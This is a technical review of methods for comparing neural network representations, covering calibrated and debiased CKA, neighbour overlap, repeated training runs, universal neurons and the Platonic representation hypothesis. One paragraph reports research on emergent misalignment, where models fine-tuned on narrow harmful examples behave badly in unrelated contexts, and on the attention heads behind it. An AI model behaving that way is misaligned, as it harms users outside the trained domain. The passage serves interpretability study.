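Reporting the highest score over all layer pairs inflates similarity a second time. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 layer pairs. The highest of 1,024 independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above their mean, compared with about 1 for the highest of four. Deeper models can therefore have higher best scores just because they have more layer pairs. Gröger and colleagues call this the "depth confounder". Neighbouring layers are similar, which reduces the effective number of comparisons but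 doesn't remove the inflation.

With about 1,000 inputs, these random fluctuations are small. If the overlaps for different inputs were independent, chance neighbour overlap at k = 10 would have a standard deviation of about 0.001, so taking the highest score from 1,024 layer pairs would raise the chance level from 0.010 to about 0.013. For CKA, the bigger problem is that pairs of higher-dimensional layers have higher chance scores, so the search favours them.

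### Calibration by shuffling the inputs

Gröger and colleagues correct both inflations with a procedure that works for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score with the correct pairing. If the final result will be the highest score over all layer pairs, compute that maximum.
2. Shuffle the order of one model's inputs, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and recompute the same result. Repeat this at least 200 times.
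3. Sort the original score together with the shuffled ones and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 values in ascending order.
4. Calculate (score − threshold)/(1 − threshold), or report zero if the score is below the threshold.

For example, a score of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. A perfect score remains 1. The procedure also gives a p-value, the share of the 201 values that are at least as high as the original score. The smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

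Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, so the search has the same effective number of comparisons as in the real data. Recomputing the maximum matters too. In a simulation by Gröger and colleagues, calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result still inflated the score.

The procedure is fast for measures based on Gram matrices or neighbour lists, because a shuffle only relabels the inputs. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles for one layer pair took 20 milliseconds with linear CKA and 52 with neighbour overlap. CCA and Procrustes need a new matrix decomposition for each shuffle.

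Gröger and colleagues first tested the procedure on unrelated random data, with 128 to 4,096 inputs and widths of 128 to 2,048. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of width to inputs, while calibrated scores stayed at zero, even for distributions with many extreme values. The false positive rate stayed at or below the intended 5%. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly as the signal got stronger. In a separate test, they used unrelated random vectors to represent the layers of models with 2 to 128 layers, and set the vectors' width to eight times the number of inputs. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers, but the calibrated maximum didn't.

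These simulations show that the method works when its main assumption holds, namely that every pairing of the inputs is equally likely if there is no real relationship. Tokens from the same document violate this assumption. Suppose there are 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and two models both place every token's ten nearest neighbours in its own document but agree on nothing else. Their neighbour overlap is about 10/999, or 0.01, which is 100 times the chance level from shuffling all the tokens freely. Shuffling tokens only within their documents gives the appropriate threshold for testing whether the models agree on more than which document each token came from.

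Calibration also doesn't protect against a single extreme text that dominates both Gram matrices. CKA is then close to 0 in nearly every shuffle, so the calibrated score stays close to 1, like the raw one.

### A problem with calibrating the highest score

The highest score and the threshold can come from different layer pairs. Suppose the best-matching pair of layers from two models has a CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.05, while another pair has a CKA of 0.45 and a chance level of 0.40. After shuffling, the second pair has the highest score, so the threshold is about 0.40. The calibrated maximum is then (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or about 0.17, although the best-matching pair would get about 0.47 against its own chance level.

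When Shi and colleagues compared four families of language models with vision models, they found that the threshold followed the largest chance level of any layer pair. For three of the families, they predicted this from the features of the individual models before computing any similarity scores involving the newly added models. The calibrated maximum is therefore a valid test of whether any layers match better than chance, but a poor measure of how closely the best ones match. Using it can also change whether similarity appears to grow with model size, which is part of the dispute over the Platonic representation hypothesis.

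Choosing the layers in advance, for example at half the depth of each model, avoids this mismatch. So does using a measure with the same chance level for all layers, such as neighbour overlap or debiased CKA.

### Debiased CKA

Debiased CKA removes the effect of the diagonal with a formula instead of shuffling. It replaces each of the three sums in CKA, one for the two models together and one for each model with itself, with an unbiased estimate that Song and colleagues derived in 2012. If K and L are the two Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, the estimate is

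[sum(K∘L) + sum(K) sum(L) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 sum(KL) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

Here sum() adds all the entries of a matrix, K∘L is the entrywise product of the two matrices, and KL is their ordinary matrix product. The first term compares the inner products between different inputs. The other two terms do the centring without reintroducing self-pairs.

Under random pairing, the expected debiased CKA is exactly zero, whatever the participation ratios. Shi and colleagues also prove that its standard deviation is √(2/(n(n − 3))), or about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs, so small negative values are normal. Debiased CKA doesn't correct for searching many layer pairs for the highest score, but at this sample size the search adds only about 0.005 to that score. Shuffling can still provide a p-value for it.

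In 2024, Murphy and colleagues proposed debiased CKA for comparing brains and networks. Gröger and colleagues compared it with their calibrated CKA on synthetic data, and the two agreed closely with and without a shared signal. They also tested a version from *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar, Chung and Lee, 2025), which also corrects for dependence between columns. With a shared signal, this version stayed near its maximum at all widths, far above the other two. The synthetic columns were independent, so the test didn't include the dependence this version is designed to correct.

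Debiased CKA is the simpler choice for comparing one pair of language model layers chosen in advance. Calibration is more useful when a measure has no debiased formula or when the reported result involves a search.

### Choosing what counts as unrelated

Random pairing tests whether two models' representations correspond at all, which is a low bar for models that process the same texts. With 1,024 texts and k = 10, a neighbour overlap of 0.02 is far outside the range of chance, but it means that the two models share, on average, only one neighbour for every five texts. The p-value therefore can't replace the size of the score.

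Comparing trained models with untrained ones tests whether training produced the similarity. Two untrained networks can have similar representations because they receive the same inputs. For example, if two random linear networks of width d receive the same random inputs with p independent dimensions, their CKA approaches about d/(d + p) as the number of inputs grows, or 0.5 when d equals p, because random linear maps partly preserve the distances between inputs. In one simulation, Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks and found a calibrated CKA of zero, but the linear example shows that this can't hold for all inputs. Random pairing doesn't remove the similarity that comes from shared inputs, so researchers have to measure it in untrained copies of the models, as a later section does for language models.

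A third baseline accounts for surface features that both models could pick up, such as text length, the final word or broad topic. Suppose 1,000 texts cover ten topics equally, and two models group them by topic but arrange the texts within each topic in unrelated ways. At k = 10, their neighbour overlap is 10/99, or about 0.10, which is ten times the random-pairing level. Shuffling texts only within their topic raises the chance level to about 0.10 too, so the calibrated score drops to about zero. For features that don't divide texts into groups, a regression can remove the part of each model's similarity table that the feature predicts. Gröger and colleagues cite one such method, which Cui and colleagues published in 2022 for RSA and CKA.

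The right baseline depends on the claim. Topic is a nuisance when testing for fine-grained agreement about meaning, but a researcher studying coarse structure may want to detect whether models group texts by topic. A claim that training leads models to the same fine-grained arrangement of meanings needs all three baselines.

### Does lower local dimension predict greater similarity?

Dimension may also be related to how similar models really are. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* that vision models with a lower local dimension tend to be more similar to each other. They estimated each model's dimension with the Levina-Bickel method, using the 100 nearest neighbours of each image. To measure similarity, they reduced each model's vectors to their top 300 principal components, fitted a linear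 map from one model to the other, and measured how much of the variance the map predicted on new images. They then averaged the results from predicting in each direction.

When the models were divided into four groups by dimension, those in the lower-dimensional groups were more similar to others in their group. Models with lower dimension also tended to be more similar to the model that performed best on ImageNet, an image-classification test, to perform better on ImageNet themselves, and to better predict human brain responses to the same images. These correlations weakened as the neighbourhoods grew. Larger models and models with more training data had lower local dimension, so size, data or performance could account for both the lower dimension and the greater similarity.

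The chance level of CKA can't explain this result, because Yu and colleagues tested their linear maps on new images, where a map between unrelated representations should predict roughly none of the variance. But dimension could affect their score in another way. Suppose two models share only their ten largest directions, and the score weights directions by their variance. The score is then about 0.9 if those ten directions hold 90% of the variance, and about 0.5 if they hold 50%. Models with a lower effective dimension would therefore seem more similar while sharing the same number of directions. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because effective dimension describes the whole set of images, and the correlations were weaker at larger scales.

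Small variations specific to one model are a more plausible cause. They add directions at short distances, which raises the local dimension, and they can't be predicted from other models' vectors, which lowers the similarity score. The correlations would then be strongest in small neighbourhoods, as Yu and colleagues found. This would also fit their finding that the estimated dimension fell as the neighbourhoods grew. The link between dimension and similarity would be real, but both estimates would partly reflect the same model-specific variation. Adding small amounts of random noise to the models' vectors would show how much such variation changes each estimate.

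The Levina-Bickel method's tendency to underestimate dimension is less likely to create the link, because it shrinks the differences between high-dimensional models but should usually keep the models in the same order.

Anyone repeating the study on language models should expect the result to depend on the similarity measure. Raw CKA could hide the relation if models with a higher local dimension also have a higher participation ratio, because their chance level would be higher. Neighbour overlap could create the relation even though its chance level doesn't depend on dimension. A heuristic formula by Shi and colleagues gives the share of neighbours that two models don't have in common as roughly

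(intrinsic dimension / 2) × relative disagreement,

where the relative disagreement is the typical mismatch between the models' distances near the edge of the neighbourhood, as a fraction of the distance itself. With a disagreement of 2%, two models lose about 10% of their shared neighbours in ten dimensions and 30% in thirty. In higher dimensions more inputs lie close to the edge of the neighbourhood, so the same mismatch moves more of them across it. Calibration doesn't remove this effect, because the chance level is k/(n − 1) in both cases.

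A study of language models could therefore report debiased CKA, neighbour overlap and the relative disagreement in distances. If lower-dimensional models shared more neighbours than higher-dimensional ones but had the same relative disagreement, dimension alone could explain the higher overlap. If their distances also agreed more closely, that would be better evidence that these models are more alike.

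## Comparing repeated training runs

The most controlled test of convergence is to train one model several times, changing only the random seed, and run every copy on the same texts. The copies have the same width, number of layers and tokeniser, so a researcher can compare layer 10 of one with layer 10 of another without searching for the best match. The scores also provide a baseline for comparing different models. If copies of one model reach a CKA of only 0.8, two different models with a CKA of 0.75 are nearly as similar as those copies.

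### What changes with the seed

A random seed usually controls several things. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the largest public set of repeated runs, varied both the starting weights and the order of the data. Its software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each run also trained on sequences that no other run saw. To isolate a smaller source of noise, *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) kept the data order fixed for two runs, which then differed only in which words the training hid and which activations it randomly switched off. The CKA between those two runs shows how large a difference this noise can produce when the method stays the same. Training four runs, one for each combination of two sets of starting weights and two data orders, would also separate the effects of starting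 weights and data order.

The 45 pairs from ten runs are not independent measurements. If nine runs have a similarity of 0.8 with one another and the tenth has 0.3 with each of them, the average over all pairs is 0.70, and the tenth run alone causes the drop from 0.8. To allow for this, *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) computes confidence intervals by leaving out one trained model at a time, along with all its pairs.

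Few research groups can afford to train large models repeatedly, so most of the evidence comes from small ones. MultiBERTs, released in 2022, contains 25 copies of BERT, but only five have intermediate checkpoints. PolyPythias has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run.

### Agreement in outputs

Van der Wal and colleagues found that runs of the same model size usually had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The only exceptions were two of the 410-million-parameter runs, which were also the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss. To check whether runs with similar accuracy also gave the same answers, the researchers compared each run's answers with those of the seed 0 run. They used Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about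 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards. If a question has four options and the answers are evenly spread over them, these values mean that two runs choose the same option about 78% and 63% of the time.

κ also depends on accuracy. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would have a κ of about 0.54 even if their errors were unrelated, because both usually choose the correct option. At 60% accuracy the figure would be only 0.22. A κ of 0.5 is therefore good evidence of shared errors in a weak model but not in a strong one.

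Next-token probabilities allow a more detailed comparison. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of five PolyPythias runs at each size on 4,662 tokens of text. It measured the difference between two runs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio of their probabilities for each possible next token, weighted by the first run's probabilities. It is 0 when the predictions are identical. Correlation would have been misleading because two untrained models both give nearly uniform probabilities, but their tiny deviations from uniformity are uncorrelated, so nearly identical predictions would have a correlation near zero.

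The runs went through four phases:

| Training steps | Agreement between runs | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Each token's overall frequency, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Probabilities that begin to depend on context |
| 2,000 onwards | Rises slowly, and faster in larger models | Probabilities that make better use of long contexts |

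The models' loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the runs were getting better at predicting text while becoming less alike. To see how this can happen, suppose two models must each predict the next word in two contexts, with four possible words, and both start by giving every word a probability of 25%. Their average loss is 1.39 and the KL divergence between them is 0. Then one model learns the first context and the other learns the second, each giving 97% to the correct word and 1% to each of the others. Each model's average loss falls to 0.71, but the KL divergence between them rises to about 1.65. The divergence falls again only when each model learns the other context too.

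In the smallest models, this last step mostly didn't happen, and the runs ended training about as far apart as they began. Runs ended with high agreement on frequent tokens and function words such as determiners and pronouns, but on rare tokens they ended further apart than they had started. The last two phases also appeared in MultiBERTs, which lacks the early checkpoints needed to look for the first two. Fehlauer and colleagues note that the learning rate was still ramping up during the most rapid changes, which may have affected their timing.

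### Agreement in representations

Whether runs agree in their outputs is a separate question from whether they agree in their representations, and some results that appear to address the second don't measure it directly. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that token representations remain similar across seeds. They trained probes for seven properties, such as part of speech and topic, and found that the probes' scores followed similar curves in every run. They also measured the angle between probes, but only between consecutive checkpoints of the same run. The similar curves are good evidence that the runs make the same information available at about the same time, but they don't show that the runs arrange inputs in the same way.

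*Logic Before Language* (2026) computed the CKA between all pairs of layers within each run. The resulting similarity patterns correlated above 0.99 across three seeds. So if layers 3 and 4 are similar in one run, they are also similar in the others, but layer 3 of one run could still be quite unlike layer 3 of another.

Neighbour overlap between runs is a more direct test. Shi and colleagues measured it for four pairs of Pythia-410M models that differed in their seed, using each input's 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10) in sets of 256 to 16,384 inputs. Because k was fixed, these neighbours were much closer in the larger sets. The typical pair's overlap fell by about 4% as the number of inputs grew 64-fold, while the overlap expected by chance fell by a factor of about 64. These runs therefore agree about as well on close neighbours as on more distant ones.

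Very small models can be much less consistent. *Context Staircase* (2026) trained ten copies of a model from small starting weights and found visibly different arrangements of the token embeddings. Different runs had learned different frequencies of the same pattern in the data. Suppose two runs each place seven tokens, numbered 0 to 6, at equal intervals around a circle. The first puts token x at x/7 of a turn, so the neighbours of token 0 are 1 and 6. The second puts token x at 2x/7 of a turn, so the neighbours of token 0 are 3 and 4. Both arrangements keep all seven tokens apart, but their neighbour overlap at k = 2 and their CKA are zero.

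The training data can reduce such differences. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) trained small transformers on artificial grammars with 30 seeds. Models trained first on only one part of the grammar had more similar representations across seeds, as measured by CKA. This was true of two-layer models but not four-layer ones, so it may not apply to language models of practical size.

### Individual neurons and features

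Two training runs can produce very similar layers without producing the same neurons. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent neurons with equal variance, and a second layer is a random rotation of the first. The CKA between them is exactly 1 because rotations don't affect it. But each neuron in the second layer is a mixture of all 4,096 neurons in the first, and its highest correlation with any one of them is only about 0.06.

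Inside a real feed-forward step, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the layer computes. This gives individual neurons a special status that coordinates of the residual stream mostly lack. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested whether the same neurons recur across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Their matching rule has three steps:

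1. Record each neuron's activations on 100 million tokens, find its most correlated neuron in each of the other four models, and average the four correlations.
2. Repeat this after randomly rotating the neurons within each layer of the other models. This gives the correlation to expect if individual neurons have no special status.
3. Subtract the second average from the first, and call the neuron universal if the difference is above 0.5.

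By this rule, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in one GPT-2 medium model were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, so the contrast between the few neurons that match closely and the many that don't is more informative than the percentages. The universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally had very high activations, and many responded to something simple, such as a particular letter, a preceding comma or medical text.

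*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five GPT-2 runs, found that universal neurons appear early in training and that over 80% of them remain universal at the next stage examined. Removing them significantly increased the models' loss, so at least some of them affect predictions.

Sparse autoencoders extract features that involve many neurons at once, which might be expected to recur more reliably than single neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested a minimum requirement for this, that the features recur when only the autoencoder's seed changes and the language model and data stay the same. An autoencoder has two vectors for each feature, one for detecting it in the activations and one for adding it back when reconstructing them. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders one to one,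 using an algorithm that maximized the average cosine between paired vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both kinds of vector gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Such a match is very unlikely by chance. In 768 dimensions, the width of the model they studied most, the best of 32,768 random vectors would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given vector.

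Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, an average of about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so they weren't simply noise. The shared proportion fell with autoencoder size and rose with training time. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the type used for these figures.

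The language model was the same each time, so these percentages show that one set of activations can have several good decompositions. They don't measure how much language models differ. If a researcher trains autoencoders on two different language models and finds 40% of the features in common, that may be as much overlap as the method can find, even between runs on the same model. A fair comparison therefore needs a baseline from training autoencoders repeatedly on each model.

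### Why identical outputs don't fix the representation

A language model computes its predictions by multiplying the final layer's vector by a matrix of output weights, so a matching change to those weights can undo any invertible linear change to the vector. Here is a two-dimensional example with two training runs and three possible next tokens, a, b and c. In both runs, token a scores zero, and the scores of b and c are the inner products of the context's vector with each token's output weights.

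| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors of four contexts | (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2), (−1, −2) | (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1), (−2, −1) |
| Output weights for b | (1, 0) | (½, 0) |
| Output weights for c | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

For the first context, both runs give b a score of 1 and c a score of 2, so the probabilities of a, b and c are 9%, 24% and 67% in both. The runs also make identical predictions for the other three contexts. But the first coordinate in run 2 is twice that in run 1, and the second is half. The first context's nearest neighbour is the third context in run 1 and the second in run 2, and the neighbour overlap at k = 1 is zero for all four contexts. CKA is 8/17, or 0.47, and would be the same for thousands of contexts with these variances. Canonical correlation analysis is unaffected by this rescaling and gives a perfect score.

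*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two models of the same width give exactly the same probabilities for every context, one model's context vectors are a fixed invertible matrix times the other's. If the probabilities are equal, so is the logarithm of the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities. That logarithm is the inner product of the context's vector with the difference between the two tokens' output weights, so each pair of tokens gives one linear equation relating the two models' vectors. For models of width d, d pairs whose differences point in independent directions give enough equations to solve for one model's vector in terms of the other's.

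The theorem requires a vocabulary of at least d + 1 tokens. GPT-2 meets this requirement because its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and its width, d, is in the hundreds or low thousands. The theorem covers only the vector that the output weights multiply, so it doesn't restrict how the middle layers represent their inputs. It also assumes that two runs have exactly equal outputs, which never happens in practice.

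### Nearly identical outputs

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have nearly equal outputs without having nearly equivalent representations. In a two-dimensional version of their construction, the output weights of four tokens A, B, C and D lie on a circle of radius ρ, at east, north, west and south. Every context has a vector of length 1 that points at the token that follows it. A second model swaps the positions of B and C, along with the vectors of the contexts they follow.

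Both models give the correct token the same high probability and disagree only about the unlikely ones. In a context followed by A, for example, the first model considers C the least likely token, while the second considers B the least likely. The KL divergence weights such disagreements by probability, so it shrinks quickly as the output weights get longer:

| Length of output weights (ρ) | 1 | 5 | 10 |
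|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct token | 53% | 98.7% | 99.99% |
| KL divergence between the models | 0.12 | 0.033 | 0.0005 |

The contexts' vectors are the same in all three columns, and no linear map turns one model's vectors into the other's. The vectors for A and C are exact opposites in the first model, and any linear map would keep them opposite, but they are at right angles in the second model. The two canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so the models share only one direction.

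A low KL divergence between runs, like the one Fehlauer and colleagues measured, therefore isn't evidence that the runs learned similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance based on differences between log-probabilities, which gives unlikely tokens much more weight, and prove that a small distance implies similar representations. They also found image classifiers with similarly good performance but substantially different representations, so the problem isn't limited to artificial constructions. Language models may be less prone to it, because the constructed example requires almost certain predictions. Text often allows several next words, and the probabilities of the alternatives then have a larger effect on the loss.

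### How weight decay can remove the freedom

Weight decay, a common part of training, continually shrinks the weights, which favours solutions with small squared weights. Shi and colleagues proved that this can be enough to determine which of several equivalent representations a model learns. Their theorem concerns a linear autoencoder, which multiplies an input by one matrix to get a representation, then multiplies that representation by a second matrix to reconstruct the input.

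With two independent input coordinates of variance 1, the simplest version multiplies each coordinate by its own number e and then by its own number w. The reconstruction is perfect whenever ew = 1, so e = 2 with w = ½ is as good as e = 1 with w = 1. During training in very small steps, e changes in proportion to w and w in proportion to e, so e² and w² change by the same amount and the difference e² − w² keeps its starting value. If this difference starts at 3.75 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second, training ends with e = 2 for the first and e = 1 for the second. A run that starts with these differences swapped ends with e = 1 and e = 2. The variances of the representations are then 4 and 1 in one run and 1 and 4 in the other, which gives a CKA of 0.47 again. More data can't make the representations more similar, because both runs already reconstruct every input perfectly.

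Weight decay adds a penalty on e² + w². Among the solutions with ew = 1, this penalty is lowest at e = w = 1, so both runs end with nearly the same values. In the general case, the runs can still differ by a rotation.

In experiments on linear autoencoders without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs came within 0.01 of perfect agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size. With weight decay, pairs reliably reached this level on all three measures from 4,096 training examples onwards. Starting from very small weights had the same effect, because e² − w² then starts close to zero.

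The evidence from nonlinear networks is mixed. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers and compared the nine coordinates that feed the output weights. With weight decay and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on distances. But all 96 pairs also agreed on neighbours without weight decay, contrary to the prediction, so something else in training had already made the runs similar. The usual optimiser for language models, AdamW, applies weight decay separately from the gradient of the loss, so training need not end at the minimum that the theorem describes. Training language models from several seeds with and without weight decay, then comparing CKA at the final layer, would be a direct test.

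### Fine-tuning runs from a shared starting point

Fine-tuning runs usually start from the same trained model, which makes agreement between them much easier to achieve. Coordinate 17 in one run still largely corresponds to coordinate 17 in another, so researchers can compare directions without first fitting a map between their representations.

One much-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow domain also starts to behave badly in unrelated contexts. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), earlier work found similar directions associated with this behaviour in separately fine-tuned models, and changing activations along those directions changed what the models did. The paper examines which attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step, produce the direction. The researchers inserted each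 head's output from a fine-tuned model into the original model and ranked the heads by how much they contributed to the direction. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in every fine-tuned model. Activations at these three heads in one fine-tuned model also partly worked as substitutes for those at the same heads in another.

This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it comes from intervening on the models. But the shared starting point could account for much of the agreement if those heads were already the easiest place to change the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning the same model on harmless data from the same domains would show whether the heads are specific to misalignment. Repeating the experiment on base models trained from different seeds would show whether the agreement depends on the shared starting point.

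Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied both training from scratch and fine-tuning in a setting where the correct arrangement is known. Small transformers learned to answer questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or the area of the triangle formed by three. The models were given city codes and answers but not coordinates. Representations varied among models trained on a single task, even between seeds for the same task. Training on two or three tasks made the models more alike, and average CKA between models with no task in common rose to about 0.85 in the later layers. Nearly all the single-task models had reached high accuracy, so good performance alone didn't produce the similarity. One likely reason multi-task training did is that a map of the cities helps with every task, while each single task can also be solved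 with a more idiosyncratic arrangement.

Park then took a model trained on all seven tasks and fine-tuned it on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. The model could also use the new cities in the other tasks after fine-tuning on questions about angles, but not after fine-tuning on distances. Models trained only on distance also had the least in common with the other single-task models. Fine-tuning on distance and another task together gave worse results than using the better of the two alone. A linear probe trained on the real cities then misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as in runs without distance questions. The Atlantic location wasn't the cause, because a model that had seen the invented cities from the beginning of training placed them as accurately as any others.

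The similarity between single-task models helped predict how a jointly trained model would respond to fine-tuning, but the relationship was weak and Park describes it as correlational. The finding also means that two models can converge on the same map during training and still store new facts in different places afterwards.

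## Testing whether different models converge as they grow

Training one model several times shows how similar networks become when only the random seed differs. The Platonic representation hypothesis is the bolder claim that networks with different architectures, training methods and even types of data become more alike as they become more capable. Huh and colleagues based it largely on comparisons between vision models and language models. In 2026, three groups repeated and extended those comparisons, and each reached a different conclusion. A fourth group argued that the disagreement comes largely from the choice of measure.

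### Why larger models might converge

Earlier work had raised the possibility that all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues add a claim about the endpoint, which they take to be a statistical model of the events that produce our data. They propose three causes:

- **Many tasks.** Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that are good enough for all of them. Predicting text from the whole internet amounts to a very large number of tasks.
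- **Capacity.** If one best representation exists, large models are more likely to be able to express it. Two small models may have to settle for different approximations.
- **Simplicity bias.** A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training favours simple ones, and this preference may get stronger with size.

Park's experiment on city maps supports the first cause, training on more tasks, because small transformers trained on several tasks learned more similar representations. The argument that larger models converge because they have more capacity is weaker. It assumes a single best representation, but models with different representations can make identical predictions. Another factor must then determine which representation a model learns, as weight decay does in a linear autoencoder. Huh and colleagues mention weight decay as a possible source of the simplicity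 bias.

They also work out one idealised case mathematically. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and each type of data, such as images or text, records every event in its own format without losing or merging any. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Its best solution gives two observations an inner product equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

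PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose dogs and balls each have a probability of 10%. If they were unrelated, they would occur together with a probability of 1%. If the true figure is 4%, their PMI is ln 4, or about 1.39. A learner trained only on images and one trained only on text would both learn this value, because the underlying events are the same. They would therefore assign the same distance to every pair of events.

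The conclusion that models converge assumes that each type of data records the world without losing information. But a caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and no photograph can show the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They suggest that when two types of data contain different information, the similarity between models' representations can rise only to a limit set by the information the data share. The derivation also covers only contrastive learners with unlimited data, whereas most language models learn by predicting the next token.

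### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another, using neighbour overlap on photographs of places. Models that did well on a set of other vision tasks were more similar to each other than weaker models were. This comparison doesn't separate competence from other things that strong models may share, such as training data.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model processed the images and the language model processed the captions. The paper measured how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10) the two models shared, using the best-matching pair of layers. This overlap rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. Language models with a higher overlap also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

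The overlap reached only 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption had about 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours in common, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference between the models. More detailed captions raised the overlap, which fits the idea that missing information limits it.

The trend depended on the measure from the start, and with CKA Huh and colleagues found only a very weak one.

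### Calibration and the Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same 1,024 images and captions with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which gave 204 model pairs. For each pair, they took the highest score over all layer pairs and calibrated it by shuffling the inputs. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability ranking.

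| Measure | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After calibration, a version of CKA that gives weight mainly to nearby inputs showed no agreement between the models. The models therefore matched in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. From this, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis in which networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They found a similar pattern for video and text, although neighbour overlap rose clearly only with the larger video models.

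Shi and colleagues object that calibrating the highest score can itself reverse a trend, because the layer pair with the highest chance level sets the threshold, which can rise faster than the score as models grow. To test this, they measured the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over vision models.

| Language models | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters | 0.89 | −0.02 |
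| LLaMA-1, 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA, 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia because the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size, while the threshold rose by only 0.006. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, halfway through the models or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA had the same sign as before in all four families. The result of Gröger and colleagues therefore doesn't rule out that overall geometry becomes more similar as models grow.

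The reversal in LLaMA-1 is weaker evidence than it looks. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, and three sizes can be ordered in only six ways, so no trend within either family can have a p-value below 1/6. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its sign if they calibrated each layer pair before taking the highest score. It fell to −0.88 instead, so the order of those two steps can't fully explain the reversal.

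Preprocessing can change the result just as much. The original study clipped extreme activations and scaled each vector to unit length. With this procedure, the BLOOMZ trends halfway through the model were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after subtracting the chance level. Without clipping, Shi and colleagues found trends of −1.00 and −0.92. Outlier coordinates are a plausible cause, since clipping limits their influence. The reversal is also a problem for the Aristotelian hypothesis, because its main evidence is the trend in neighbour overlap.

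### Much larger test sets

An input's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, which is not very close. In a small collection, two models may pick the same nearest neighbour for a photograph of a car simply because there are few other cars. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million images and captions. With more to choose from, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model may find a caption about the same model of car.

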